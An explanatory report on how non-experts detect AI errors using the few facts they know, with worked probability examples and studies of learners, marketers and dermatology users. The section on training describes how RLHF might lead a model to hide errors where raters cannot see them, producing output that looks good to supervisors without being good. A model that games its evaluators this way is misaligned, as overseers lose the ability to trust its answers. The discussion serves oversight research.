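# How well non-experts catch AI errors by comparing answers with the few facts they know

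## What is an anchor fact, and why do people check AI answers this way?

An anchor fact is something a person already knows that bears on a claim in an AI system's answer. People who are not experts in a subject often check an answer against the few anchor facts they have, and if those points look right, they tend to accept the rest. This habit affects what people come to believe from chatbots. It also affects the chatbots, because developers train them partly on human judgments of their answers.

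### An answer about bananas

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the basics about bananas. Cut into separate claims, the answer comes to this:

1. A banana is, botanically, a berry.
2. The banana plant is a giant herb and not a tree.
3. Most bananas in European and American shops belong to one group of varieties, the Cavendish.
4. The Cavendish replaced an earlier favourite, the Gros Michel, after Panama disease devastated it.
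5. A virus causes Panama disease.
6. Cultivated bananas rarely have fertile seeds, so growers plant offshoots.
7. Exporters pick the fruit green.
8. Ships carry it at about 13 °C.
9. People probably first domesticated the banana in New Guinea.
10. Ecuador grows more bananas than any other country.

Eight of the claims are true. Claim 5 is false because Panama disease comes from a fungus. Claim 10 is also false because India grows more than five times as many bananas as Ecuador. Ecuador does lead the world in banana exports, which makes the mistake easy to believe.

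The reader happens to know three things about bananas: shops mostly sell Cavendish, exporters pick the fruit green, and India is the largest grower. So the reader can confirm claims 3 and 7 and refute claim 10. The reader knows nothing to compare the other seven claims with, and must look them up or take them on trust. Six of those seven are true, but the one about the virus is false.

This reader is a *non-expert checker*, someone who judges an answer but can't verify all of it from their own knowledge. *Coverage* is the share of an answer's claims for which the checker holds an anchor fact, here three out of ten, or 30%. It depends on both the person and the answer. A fruit importer would have high coverage of this answer and perhaps none of an answer about contract law. The count is approximate because an anchor fact may support only part of a claim. For example, anyone who has eaten a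 banana knows that it has no hard pips, which supports about half of claim 6.

People can miss an error even when they know the fact it contradicts. Many people associate Ecuador with bananas, so a reader who knows about India may still skim past claim 10. Psychologists call this *knowledge neglect*, the failure to use a fact one knows when reading something that contradicts it. The *noticing rate* is the chance that a checker spots an error that contradicts a fact they know. Only people who know the fact are counted, so if 100 people who know about India read the answer and 60 of them object to Ecuador, the noticing rate is 60%.

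Some readers will notice that an answer conflicts with a fact they know but accept it anyway, because they assume the chatbot knows better. This is *deference*, which means adopting the model's answer because you have no view or distrust your own.

Checkers can make two kinds of mistake. A *false acceptance* is judging a wrong answer to be right. (Some papers call it a false positive, where "positive" means "approved".) A *false alarm* is judging a correct claim to be wrong. For example, someone who feels certain that bananas grow on trees will mark claim 2 as wrong, because the mistaken belief feels just like an anchor fact to them.

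"Anchor fact" is a convenient label, not an established term. An anchor fact is useful because it is relevant to the answer being checked. The term is unrelated to *anchoring bias*, the pull of a first number on a later estimate. For example, someone who hears the number 20 and then guesses how many countries grow bananas will tend to guess lower than someone who first hears 300, although neither number is relevant to the answer, which is about 135.

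### Two uses of an anchor fact

One use of an anchor fact is to catch an error in a claim it contradicts. A reader who knows that India grows the most bananas can tell that claim 10 is wrong to name Ecuador. But this doesn't help the reader check other claims, such as what causes Panama disease.

People also use anchor facts as a spot check, judging the unfamiliar claims by how many of the familiar ones are right. If claim 10 named India instead of Ecuador, the reader would score the answer three out of three, decide that the chatbot is reliable on bananas, and believe the false claim about the virus. With Ecuador, the score is two out of three, and it is much less clear what the reader should do. Rejecting the whole answer would discard six true claims that were new to the reader, but correcting only Ecuador would leave the false claim about the virus.

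Anyone who relies on a spot check assumes that errors are about as common among the unfamiliar claims as among the familiar ones. An auditor has grounds for assuming this because they pull receipts at random, but the banana reader checked three claims they happened to know about.

### Why people check this way

The most obvious reason people check answers this way is that full checking takes time, and they use chatbots to save time. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025, with an open question about whether, why and how they checked AI results. One respondent wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step". Of the 890 people who gave usable replies, 75% described checking at least sometimes, and 25% mentioned comparing the result with other sources.

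In the same survey, 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or absurd, or contradicts what they already know. The habit is probably more common than that, since the figure includes only people who thought to mention it. One respondent said that knowing enough about a subject to feel able to judge the answer was a reason not to look anything up, which is almost exactly the spot check.

A smaller survey found a similar pattern. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, asked 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, about false but plausible statements from ChatGPT. 51% said they verify selectively, 38% said always and 11% said never. One selective checker verified answers only if they "seem wrong or unclear to me". Another was more likely to check when the stakes were high and they knew little about the subject, which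 looks like a better rule. Both surveys rely on self-reports, which are a weak guide here. In the smaller survey, some people who said they always verify also admitted to relying on AI summaries uncritically.

Many errors look wrong only to people who know the relevant facts. "A virus causes Panama disease," for example, looks plausible unless the reader knows that the cause is a fungus. Kelley and colleagues warn that people who verify an answer only when something seems suspicious may skip verification if it contains only errors they cannot spot.

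Readers have other cues besides anchor facts. *More than true or false*, a psychology paper on how people process scientific claims, summarises Brashier and Marsh's proposal that intuitive judgments of truth draw on three sources: how often statements are true in general, how easy the statement feels to take in, and whether it fits with what is in memory. Only the last is a comparison with anchor facts. For the seven unfamiliar banana claims, the reader has only the other two, and both make claims from a fluent chatbot that is usually right seem true.

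Better tools can reduce the problem but not eliminate it. *VArify* (2026) describes software that helps food scientists verify a language model's answers by showing the information the system retrieved. Users can compare this information with what they know, explore anything new to them, or ask why something they expected is missing. But if the system doesn't retrieve a relevant piece of information and the user doesn't already know it, nothing on the screen prompts them to look for it.

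### Why it matters for training

For some tasks, a computer can tell whether a model has succeeded. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go from wins and losses and probably makes good moves that top players could not reliably recognise as good. No such signal exists for a good account of bananas or for good health advice, Cotra's main example, so developers rely on people to judge the answers.

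The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In its common form, the model writes several answers to a question and people say which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences. The developers then adjust the first model so that the reward model gives its answers higher scores.

The score is a *proxy reward*, a stand-in for correctness that tracks predicted approval. Suppose the banana reader is one of the people giving feedback. They mark the answer down for the mistake about Ecuador, and with enough such feedback the model makes fewer mistakes of that kind. The mistake about the virus goes unpenalized. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) describe a training protocol that makes the gap between approval and correctness especially clear. The model picks one of two answers and argues for it, and its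 reward is how likely an evaluator then thinks the answer is to be right, so a wrong answer gets the same reward as an equally persuasive right one.

This kind of training might therefore remove the errors that checkers can see and leave the others unchanged, which is *selective correction*. Or it might make errors more frequent where checkers cannot see them, which is *error displacement*. Selective correction requires only that raters have patchy knowledge, while error displacement also requires a reason for hidden errors to score better than the truth. A commenter on Cotra's post thought the most likely failure was "something designed to look good to human supervisors without actually being good", and Cotra agreed that this was a major problem to watch for.

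Hiring experts as raters helps as long as some experts know more than the model. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to work after that, by letting people judge the work of AI systems that know more than they do. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) describe the aim as supervision that stays reliable once models know important things that people don't, or are trying to mislead people.

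### Sandwiching

Such methods are hard to test because nobody can tell whether the overseers judged the model correctly without knowing whether it was right. Cotra proposed a way around this called *sandwiching*. Researchers choose a task on which the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, then look for ways to help the less capable group reach the more capable group's judgments.

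In the medical version, people with no clinical training try to get reliable health advice from a model. They can question, cross-examine or retrain it, but they can't consult a doctor or the medical literature. Once they are satisfied, doctors assess the result. If the doctors find mistakes, the researchers revise the method and try again. The researchers hope to find a method reliable enough to work without the doctors, because no expert will be able to check a model that outperforms all of them. The doctors' assessments also let researchers count the wrong answers that non-experts accept. The banana reader, for example, will never discover the virus error alone, but a plant pathologist would spot it in seconds.

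Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in which non-experts could talk to the model but not retrain it, and an existing answer key replaced the experts. On multiple-choice exam questions and on questions about a long story with a five-minute limit, people working with the model did better than either the people or the model alone. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the idea to users who ask an AI for software in ordinary language and cannot reliably check the result. It measures success by how close the outcome under non-expert supervision comes to the outcome under expert supervision.

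### What kinds of evidence exist

Sandwiching experiments, which belong to AI oversight research, use hard questions with known answers, but they usually apply the label "non-expert" to a whole group. Bowman and colleagues dropped two of their ten participants for doing too well without help (one scored 84% on the exam questions, against 57% for the others), because the design needs people who lack knowledge the model has. They tested unassisted performance afterwards, on different questions, so the results do not show which facts each person brought to a given question. This matters because Recchia and colleagues, who reanalysed the data, suggest that some of the human-model teams' gain on the exam questions may have come from people simply answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't.

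In some human-computer interaction studies, researchers plant errors in AI output and see whether participants notice them. The rate depends on what counts as noticing. In one condition of *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants named the planted problem in 38% of faulty responses, reported noticing it in 50%, and either noticed it or suspected something in 73%.

Many experiments in the same field have studied when people follow AI advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems* (2026) summarises several in which knowledge of the subject helped, including one where people who knew about lending were better at judging when to trust an AI adviser. It also cautions that much of this evidence comes from people accepting or rejecting a single recommendation. That task differs from reading an answer with ten claims, only three of which are familiar.

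Other evidence comes from psychology research on reading and belief, most of which doesn't involve AI. In the first experiment of *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, when 30% of the statements were true, participants judged 15% of new false statements about known facts to be true, compared with 32% of those about unknown facts. Knowledge helps people judge isolated statements, but it does not eliminate errors.

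Few experiments first establish what each checker knows and then show them AI errors inside and outside that knowledge. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reviewed 121 user studies and found that only 57 reported how much participants knew about the subject. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, add that most studies rely on people's ratings of their own knowledge, which may not be accurate. In 45% of the studies that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) examined, the task had no connection to the participants' expertise.

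Recchia and colleagues come closer. In their first study, before any contact with the model, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, and rated their confidence. But the researchers chose questions that participants were unlikely to know, and only 55% of the first answers were right, barely better than chance. We can therefore learn much more from the study about people with almost no anchor facts than about people with three out of ten. For the right order of events, we have to turn to reading research. In the experiment described in *More than true or false*, Fazio and colleagues asked people simple questions, such as which ocean is the largest, and two weeks later gave them stories with some of those facts wrong.

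## How likely is a checker who knows a few facts to catch an error?

Under simple assumptions, a reader who has anchor facts for a quarter of an answer's claims has about a 28% chance of catching at least one of two errors in it. This figure is a calculation rather than an experimental result. Changing the assumptions one at a time shows which of them affect it most.

### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot writes a biography of Marie Curie that contains 20 claims, two of them false. The reader has anchor facts for five of the claims, so coverage, *c*, is 5/20, or 0.25. Suppose also that the noticing rate, *d*, is 0.6.

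Take one of the errors. The chance that it falls on a claim for which the reader has an anchor fact is 0.25, and the chance that the reader then notices it is 0.6. Multiplying these gives a 0.15 chance of a catch and a 0.85 chance of a miss. The chance of missing both errors is about 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.72, which leaves a 28% chance of catching at least one. For *k* errors, the formula is:

chance of at least one catch ≈ 1 − (1 − *cd*)^*k*

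This is an approximation because it allows two errors to fall on the same claim, which can't happen. The exact figure is based on the 190 ways to place two errors among 20 claims.

| Where the two errors fall | Ways | Chance of at least one catch |
|---|---|---|
| Both on claims without an anchor fact | 105 | 0 |
| One on a claim with an anchor fact, one on a claim without | 75 | 0.6 |
| Both on claims with an anchor fact | 10 | 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84 |

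The exact chance is therefore (75 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.84) / 190, or 28.1%.

A reader who noticed every conflict with a known fact would catch at least one error in 85 of the 190 cases, or 45%. In the other 105, closer attention would not help, because the reader doesn't know either of the facts the answer gets wrong. Learning five more facts would help slightly more than perfect attention, raising the chance to 51% even if the reader still noticed only 60% of conflicts. At that noticing rate, a reader who knew all 20 facts would still miss both errors 16% of the time.

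Vets use the same formula to decide how many animals to test for a disease. In the version in *Important formulae for surveillance* (Sergeant, 2012), the share of the herd tested replaces coverage, the test's sensitivity replaces the noticing rate, and the number of infected animals replaces the number of errors. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the "clean trade" of aquatic animals* (Brunner, 2020) has an example of a shipment of 100 salamanders, three of them infected, and a swab test that detects 80% of infections. An inspector must swab 79 of the salamanders to have a 95% chance of finding at least one infection. Similarly, a checker who notices 80% of the errors their facts cover would need to know 79% of an answer to have the same chance of catching at least one of three errors in 100 claims, and few people who ask a chatbot about a subject already know that much.

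### What the formula assumes

The calculation rests on five assumptions:

1. An error is equally likely to fall on any claim, whatever the reader knows.
2. Each anchor fact bears on only one claim.
3. The reader's anchor facts are all true, so the reader never objects to a correct claim.
4. The reader is equally likely to notice any error that contradicts an anchor fact, and noticing one doesn't affect the chance of noticing another.
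5. A reader who notices a conflict objects to the claim.

The last of these assumptions fails when readers defer to the chatbot, but the calculation can easily account for that. If a third of the readers who notice a conflict assume that the chatbot knows better, the effective noticing rate drops from 0.6 to 0.4, and the chance of an objection drops from 28% to 19%.

Random placement matters much more. If both errors fall on claims for which the reader has no anchor fact, the chance of a catch is 0%, however careful the reader is. An error can also fall on something the reader knows very well. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts examined a language model's answers to questions about scholarly papers. At first they rarely caught false citation details, and one expert did so only by noticing errors in their own name. A reader's own name is an anchor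 fact with a noticing rate close to 100%, but it covers very few citations.

### When knowledge and errors cluster

People tend to know several facts about one part of a subject and none about another. Suppose the biography makes five claims about each of four subtopics: Curie's childhood, her research, her family and her work during the First World War. The reader has seen a documentary about her war work and can check those five claims, but none of the others.

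If the errors still fall at random, the chance of catching at least one stays at 28%. But suppose the errors also cluster, with both in the same subtopic. There is a one-in-four chance that this subtopic is the war, in which case the reader catches at least one error 84% of the time. If it is any other subtopic, the reader catches nothing. The overall chance is 0.25 × 0.84, or 21%.

The chance of catching an error falls only when the reader's facts and the errors both cluster by subtopic. If the errors share a subtopic but the reader knows two facts about one subtopic and one about each of the others, the chance is 29%, slightly higher than with random placement. Five facts spread across subtopics are therefore more useful than five about the same one, at least for detecting that something is wrong.

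The same problem affects surveys of livestock, since cows in one herd are more alike than cows from different herds. In an example from *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, a survey for brucellosis, a bacterial infection, would need 545 cattle if infections were independent, but 1,477 with 20 animals from each herd and a typical degree of clustering.

AI errors seem to cluster, although the evidence isn't about subtopics. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) examined 40 answers that three AI tools gave to questions about a set of documents. Only 12 contained hallucinations (statements that the documents didn't support), usually several each. The average per faulty answer was 4 for Gemini, 3 for NotebookLM and 1.5 for ChatGPT. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) found that, within long answers, a run of errors made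 the model less accurate on the next fact. If neighbouring facts in an answer usually belong to the same subtopic, such runs would cluster errors by subtopic, which lowers the reader's chance of catching one.

### When claims depend on each other

An anchor fact can also expose an error in a claim that it doesn't directly address. Suppose the biography states that Curie won her second Nobel Prize in 1911, at the age of 54. The reader has no idea how old she was when she won it but knows that she was born in 1867. Subtraction gives an age of 43 or 44, so something is wrong. The reader can't tell from this whether the mistake is in the year or the age. (It is in the age. She was 44.)

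Links like this raise effective coverage. Suppose each of the reader's five anchor facts is also relevant to one further claim, but the reader makes that connection only half as often as they notice a direct conflict. The noticing rate is then 0.6 for five claims, 0.3 for another five and zero for the remaining ten. This raises the chance of catching at least one error from 28% to 40%.

Readers can catch some errors without outside knowledge, because another part of the answer contradicts them. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), a study of AI reviewers, planted errors of this kind in research papers. In one example, the planted text reports a 2.5× speed-up, while the results section still gives 2.25×. A reader who knows nothing about the subject could catch this error by comparing the two numbers.

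But links between claims can also produce errors that agree with each other. If a model gets Curie's birth year wrong and calculates every age in her biography from it, the ages will all be wrong but consistent. Checking whether they fit together wouldn't reveal the error, though a reader who knows her real birth year could reject them all. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) argues that such errors are common in multi-step answers, because an early misreading tends to make everything that depends on it wrong too, but the paper doesn't measure how often this happens. The experts in *An Expert Schema* found explanations that were internally consistent but wrong, which non-experts might have found credible.

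### When the checker is wrong

A *false anchor* is a mistaken belief that the reader takes for an anchor fact. It can cause false alarms, as the belief that bananas grow on trees does, but it can also hide errors. Suppose the reader believes that Marie Curie discovered radioactivity. (Henri Becquerel discovered it, and Curie named it.) If the biography wrongly credits Curie, the reader will accept the error with more confidence than someone who had no view.

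Language models can repeat misconceptions that their readers hold, because they learn from text that contains them. *DECK* (2026), which classifies hallucinations by how consistently and confidently a model produces them, describes how an AI-written biography might include both a common misconception and invented details about obscure dates. Readers who share the misconception will miss it, and most readers won't know enough to catch the invented details.

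A single false anchor fact makes a large difference. Suppose that one of the reader's five anchor facts is false, that the reader notices conflicts with it 60% of the time, and that any error the chatbot makes on that point matches the false belief. The chance of catching a real error drops from 28% to 23%. The chatbot is right on that point 90% of the time, so the chance of a false alarm is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%. The reader is right about four facts out of five, yet is more than twice as likely to object to a true claim as to a false one. This happens because most of the chatbot's claims are true, so they conflict with a false anchor far more often than with a true one.

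The reader with one false anchor will object to something in 64% of such biographies, compared with 28% for the reader whose anchor facts are all true. In a study that recorded only whether people rejected a faulty answer, the less knowledgeable reader would therefore score far higher. To avoid this, researchers need to ask people which claim is wrong, or include some answers without errors and count the false alarms. In the salamander example, Brunner deals with false positives by investigating every positive result with further independent tests. A reader can do something similar by looking a fact up before correcting the chatbot.

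### Catching one error and catching them all

So far, a catch has meant finding at least one error. That is enough if the reader then discards the answer or has an expert check it, but not if the reader corrects that error and uses the rest. In the original example, the reader has only a 1.9% chance of catching both errors, because both must fall on claims with an anchor fact (10 of the 190 possible pairs) and the reader must notice both (0.6 × 0.6).

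| Variation on the 20-claim biography with two errors | At least one caught | Both caught | Average number caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five anchor facts, errors at random | 28% | 1.9% | 0.30 |
| The same, with perfect noticing | 45% | 5.3% | 0.50 |
| Knowledge and errors both clustered | 21% | 9.0% | 0.30 |
| Five more claims open to indirect checks | 40% | 4.7% | 0.45 |
| One of the five anchor facts false | 23% | 1.1% | 0.24 |
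| Anchor facts for all 20 claims | 84% | 36% | 1.20 |
| Both errors outside the reader's knowledge | 0% | 0% | 0 |

In this table, clustering lowers the chance of catching at least one error but makes catching both almost five times as likely. The average number caught stays the same because the catches are concentrated in fewer answers. Clustering therefore hurts a reader who wants a warning that an answer is unreliable, but it helps one who wants an answer with no errors and happens to know the right subtopic.

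An answer with more errors is also easier to flag but much harder to repair. If the biography has five errors instead of two, the chance of catching at least one rises to 58%, while the chance of catching all five falls to about one in 200,000. On average, the checker misses more than four.

### Estimating how many errors remain

Editors and software testers have a related problem when they use the number of errors they have found to estimate how many they have missed. Two of their methods might help a non-expert checker, but both depend on the missed errors being about as easy to find as the ones already found.

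The first method is *error seeding*. Someone plants known errors in a document, and the share of them that a reviewer finds is an estimate of the share of real errors found. If the reviewer finds 6 of 10 planted errors and 12 real ones, the document has an estimated 12 / 0.6, or 20, real errors, 8 of them still hidden. But if the real errors are subtler than the planted ones and the reviewer finds only 30% of them, there are 40, and 28 are still hidden.

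Partial knowledge makes the problem worse. Suppose a long report has 1,000 claims and 100 real errors, and someone plants another 100 errors at random. A reader with the same coverage and noticing rate as before will find about 15 of the planted errors. If the real errors are also spread at random, the reader will find about 15 of those too, and the estimate of real errors will be correct. If the real errors all lie outside the reader's knowledge, the reader will find none of them, and the method will estimate that there are zero.

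Planting errors that resemble real ones is hard. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* describes an experiment with 17 programs that different people had written to do the same job. The researchers made 408 versions, each with one planted error. Overall, planted and real errors were about equally hard to find, which supports the method. But individual errors varied greatly in difficulty, and a planted error occasionally corrected a real one. Andrews (2005) found that errors planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones, which would make the estimate of remaining errors too high.

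Using AI to plant errors may not solve this, because the errors can look realistic without being typical. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators mistook 84% of AI-generated faulty programs for students' work. But the AI's errors were mostly textbook mistakes, neater and less varied than the students'.

The second method is *capture-recapture*, which biologists developed to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, then count how many animals in a second catch are marked. To estimate the number of errors in a text, two reviewers read it separately, and the errors both find correspond to the marked animals in the second catch. If one reviewer finds 10 errors, the other finds 8, and 4 are the same, the estimated total is 10 × 8 / 4, or 20. Together they have found 14 different errors, so about 6 remain.

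Suppose one reviewer finds 10 errors and a second finds 8, including 4 of the first reviewer's 10. The second reviewer probably finds about 40% of all errors, so the estimated total is 20 (10 × 8 ÷ 4). *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) traces this formula to the mathematician George Pólya and proves that it is very likely to be close to the truth when the text has many errors and the two proofreaders detect them independently. If the reviewers find no errors in common, the formula divides by zero and gives no answer (Cut-the-Knot, *Proofreading Example*).

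Suppose two readers check the 1,000-claim report, and each knows a different random quarter of the facts. Each will find about 15 of the 100 errors, with an average overlap of 2.25. Multiplying their counts and dividing by the overlap gives 15 × 15 / 2.25, or 100, which is the correct total. Any single estimate could be far off because the overlap is so small. If the readers went to the same school and know the same quarter, each still finds about 15 errors, but the overlap rises to 9. The estimate is then 15 × 15 / 9, or 25, which is the number of errors within their shared knowledge. The other 75 don't affect the calculation, and the readers' close agreement makes the report look nearly clean.

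False alarms, by contrast, make the estimate too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes an equivalent problem in ecology, where mistakes in genetic identification create "ghost" animals that nobody recaptures, so the population seems larger than it is. If the first reviewer in the earlier example had also marked five correct claims as wrong, the estimate would have risen from 20 to 30.

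Even among trained reviewers, differences in how hard defects are to find cause large underestimates of how many there are. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, tested the capture-recapture method on software requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects. With two inspectors, the median estimates from three of the standard formulas were 36% to 52% below the true number. They concluded that the method needs at least four inspectors and a formula that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. El Emam and Laitenberger (2001), in *Evaluating capture-recapture models with two inspectors*, were more positive about using only two, but they relied on simulations and found that the best formula works well when its assumptions hold.

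Rereading the text doesn't solve the problem either. Tierney (1983), in *The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading*, notes that "adn" and "hte" are much easier to spot than a misspelling in the title of a German journal, and proves that anyone who assumes a single detection rate will underestimate how many errors remain. For example, suppose a text has equal numbers of easy and hard errors, and on each reading a proofreader has a 90% chance of spotting each easy one and a 30% chance of spotting each hard one. Using the average rate of 60%, one would expect 6% of the errors to remain after three readings, but the correct figure is 17%, and nearly all of those are hard ones. For a reader with no relevant anchor fact, the detection rate may be close to zero, in which case rereading won't help.

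Having experts check a sample of the claims that a checker accepted is more reliable, because it doesn't require assuming that missed errors resemble caught ones. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) did this for an automated checker that had accepted 14,274 claims. Experts reviewed 100 of them and found five that were wrong. The researchers estimated from this that about 450 of the accepted claims might be wrong. None of the five was an outright invention. Two gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline gives 170.

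## How often do non-experts catch AI errors, and how much does partial knowledge help?

In experiments, non-experts miss most AI errors, even when they have time, reference material and a reason to look. Knowing more about the subject helps, but there are no good measurements of how much. When a person and a model together do better than either alone, the person may just be answering the questions they know and copying the model's answers to the rest.

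### A statistics tutor with planted errors

The reader of the Marie Curie biography had a 15% chance of catching any one error. That figure came from assumed numbers, but an experiment with real learners found much the same rate (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025, *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*). The researchers built a chatbot that taught introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about whatever the learner was studying. The 177 participants, a mix of college students and other adults, asked it questions as they worked through practice problems, and could use an online textbook and search engines throughout. Every reply had a button for reporting problems, and the researchers paid a small bonus for reports.

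Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a release from Li's university, reports that learners had, on average, about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error. When they ran into errors, they got 25–30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60–66% in a group whose chatbot made none. The study was quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but few such differences would cut scores in half.

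The match with the biography example is a coincidence. Coverage of 25% and a noticing rate of 60% give a 15% chance of a catch, but so do coverage of 50% and a noticing rate of 30%. We therefore can't tell from the 15% whether most learners lacked the relevant facts and needed to learn more statistics before using the chatbot, or had the facts and needed to read more carefully. The 15% also counts only the errors that learners reported. The share of problems they solved was higher than the share of errors they reported, so some of them probably ignored or worked around a wrong reply without pressing the button.

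The interviews are more informative than the percentage because they show that some participants decided whether to verify a reply by comparing it with what they already knew. If they saw no conflict, Li told Stevens News, "they felt there was no need to check". Kelley and colleagues warned about this habit. People who rely on it check a reply only when they already know enough to notice a conflict.

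Other participants deferred, especially when the topic was new to them. Those who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors correctly more often.

People with less chatbot experience and non-native English speakers were less likely to report errors. The errors lowered practice scores more for learners who knew less about the subject and for women. Oddly, prior knowledge was linked to the scores but not to reporting. Learners who already knew some statistics may have been able to solve problems without the chatbot's help, whether or not they noticed its mistakes. If so, their knowledge protected them by making them less dependent on the chatbot, and it may not have made them much better at checking it.

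Li and colleagues report that undetected errors also lowered learners' belief in their own ability. Li suggests that teachers hold the chatbot back until students have learned the basics. The team has since tested changes to the chatbot's style, in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (2026).

### People who know the business but not the method

Beginners in statistics may miss errors because they know no relevant facts, but marketing staff reviewing an analysis of marketing data should know plenty. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) asked ten marketing and sales professionals to review eight analyses by Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's 2024 language model. The data covered 27 weeks of sales and marketing at an imaginary television company. None of the reviewers had worked in programming or data science, so they read a plain description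 of the model's method and results instead of the code.

A highlighted note on each task warned reviewers that the AI often made mistakes and that some were hard to notice. Reviewers had to restate the method in their own words before criticising it, and the best three earned $6 on top of their $8 fee. Even so, the group caught no flaw consistently, and each of the ten missed some flaws that could have led to bad business decisions.

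Reviewers missed some errors that they must have known enough to catch. One task asked why sales suddenly peaked on certain dates. The model's analysis ignored holidays, and most reviewers didn't object, although almost everyone who works in marketing knows that holidays affect sales. In another task, the model looked for the levels of advertising and other factors that would maximise sales, but it considered only levels within the company's past range. No reviewer pointed out that the company could spend more than it ever had.

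In the terms of the biography example, coverage was probably high for these flaws and the noticing rate was low. But these flaws were omissions, unlike a false claim about bananas. The analysis left out holidays, so no sentence in it contradicted what a marketer knows. To catch the flaw, a reviewer had to think of what a good analysis would include and notice that it was missing. Virk and Liu found that reviewers flagged explicit mistakes more often than omissions. They attributed the difficulty to using familiar knowledge in an unfamiliar technical setting, and knowledge neglect may also have contributed.

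The reviewers found real problems, including technical ones. Of the flaws they identified, 72% involved data science, 33% involved marketing and 41% needed neither kind of expertise. (A flaw could belong to more than one category.) These shares depend on how many flaws of each kind there were to find, so they don't show that marketers are better at criticising statistics than marketing. Five of the ten reviewers noticed that the model had tested only $1,000 when asked about prices between $800 and $1,200. They could notice this without outside knowledge by comparing the answer with the question.

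Some criticisms were wrong. For example, a real estate manager objected that more of the data should be used to test a model than to train it, which is the reverse of normal practice.

Virk and Liu then ran a second survey, with 18 people and new analyses, to see whether the layout was the problem. This time the description was a list of clear steps, and for half the tasks each step also showed two alternatives the model could have chosen. Eight of nine people caught the pricing flaw when they saw only the steps, but only four of nine did when they also saw the alternatives. Yet on four other tasks, the people who saw alternatives found the most flaws, mostly ones unrelated to the alternatives. Perhaps the alternatives made people think harder when the alternatives weren't too technical, but with nine people per version, these differences could easily be due to chance.

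### Lay people, medical students and doctors

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared groups with very different amounts of knowledge. They asked 623 people without medical training to decide whether photographs of skin showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. Everyone judged 12 photographs, both with and without an AI's prediction. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right about ten and wrong about two.

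With the AI's help, people's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, but they would have scored 83.3% by copying every prediction. The effect depended on what came with the prediction. Some people saw only a confidence score, some also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI, and some saw similar images. The rest read an explanation by GPT-4V, a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that can process images.

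| What came with the prediction | Change in accuracy when the AI was right (points) | Change when the AI was wrong (points) | AI accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | +8.6 | −14.6 | 63% |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | 62% |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | 61% |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | 61% |

The last column, calculated from the two before it, gives the AI accuracy at which the gains and losses would cancel out, assuming that people reacted to a worse AI in the same way. The written explanations made people follow both right and wrong predictions more. But the figure in the last column hardly changes from row to row, so the explanations didn't make people noticeably better at telling the two apart.

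Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, told MIT News that a wrong model hurts performance more than a right one helps it (Zewe, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*). Part of the difference arises because people's first judgments are mostly right, so wrong advice has more good judgments to spoil than right advice has bad ones to fix. If unaided accuracy was about 70% on both kinds of photograph, right advice with a written explanation corrected a net 13 of every 30 wrong judgments, while wrong advice spoiled a net 21 of every 70 right ones. On that assumption, people resisted bad advice somewhat more than good advice, though not nearly enough.

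One example helps show why the explanations were persuasive. The AI had labelled an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma, with an explanation that included "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Anyone can check that against the photograph. Asymmetry is a standard warning sign of melanoma, but some harmless moles are asymmetrical too, and most lay people don't know that. They can confirm the asymmetry, which makes the diagnosis they can't judge more believable. This is like the spot check on bananas, except that people check the claim against the photograph instead of facts they already know.

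Doctors seemed to do much better. The researchers gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph in their own words. Without the AI, their first choice was right 11.5% of the time. The AI, which was right in about 79% of cases, raised this by 21.5 percentage points, and its wrong predictions had almost no effect on accuracy. Zewe reports that Xu attributes this to clinicians already having a diagnosis in mind and checking the AI against their training, while lay people use the AI's explanation to form an opinion.

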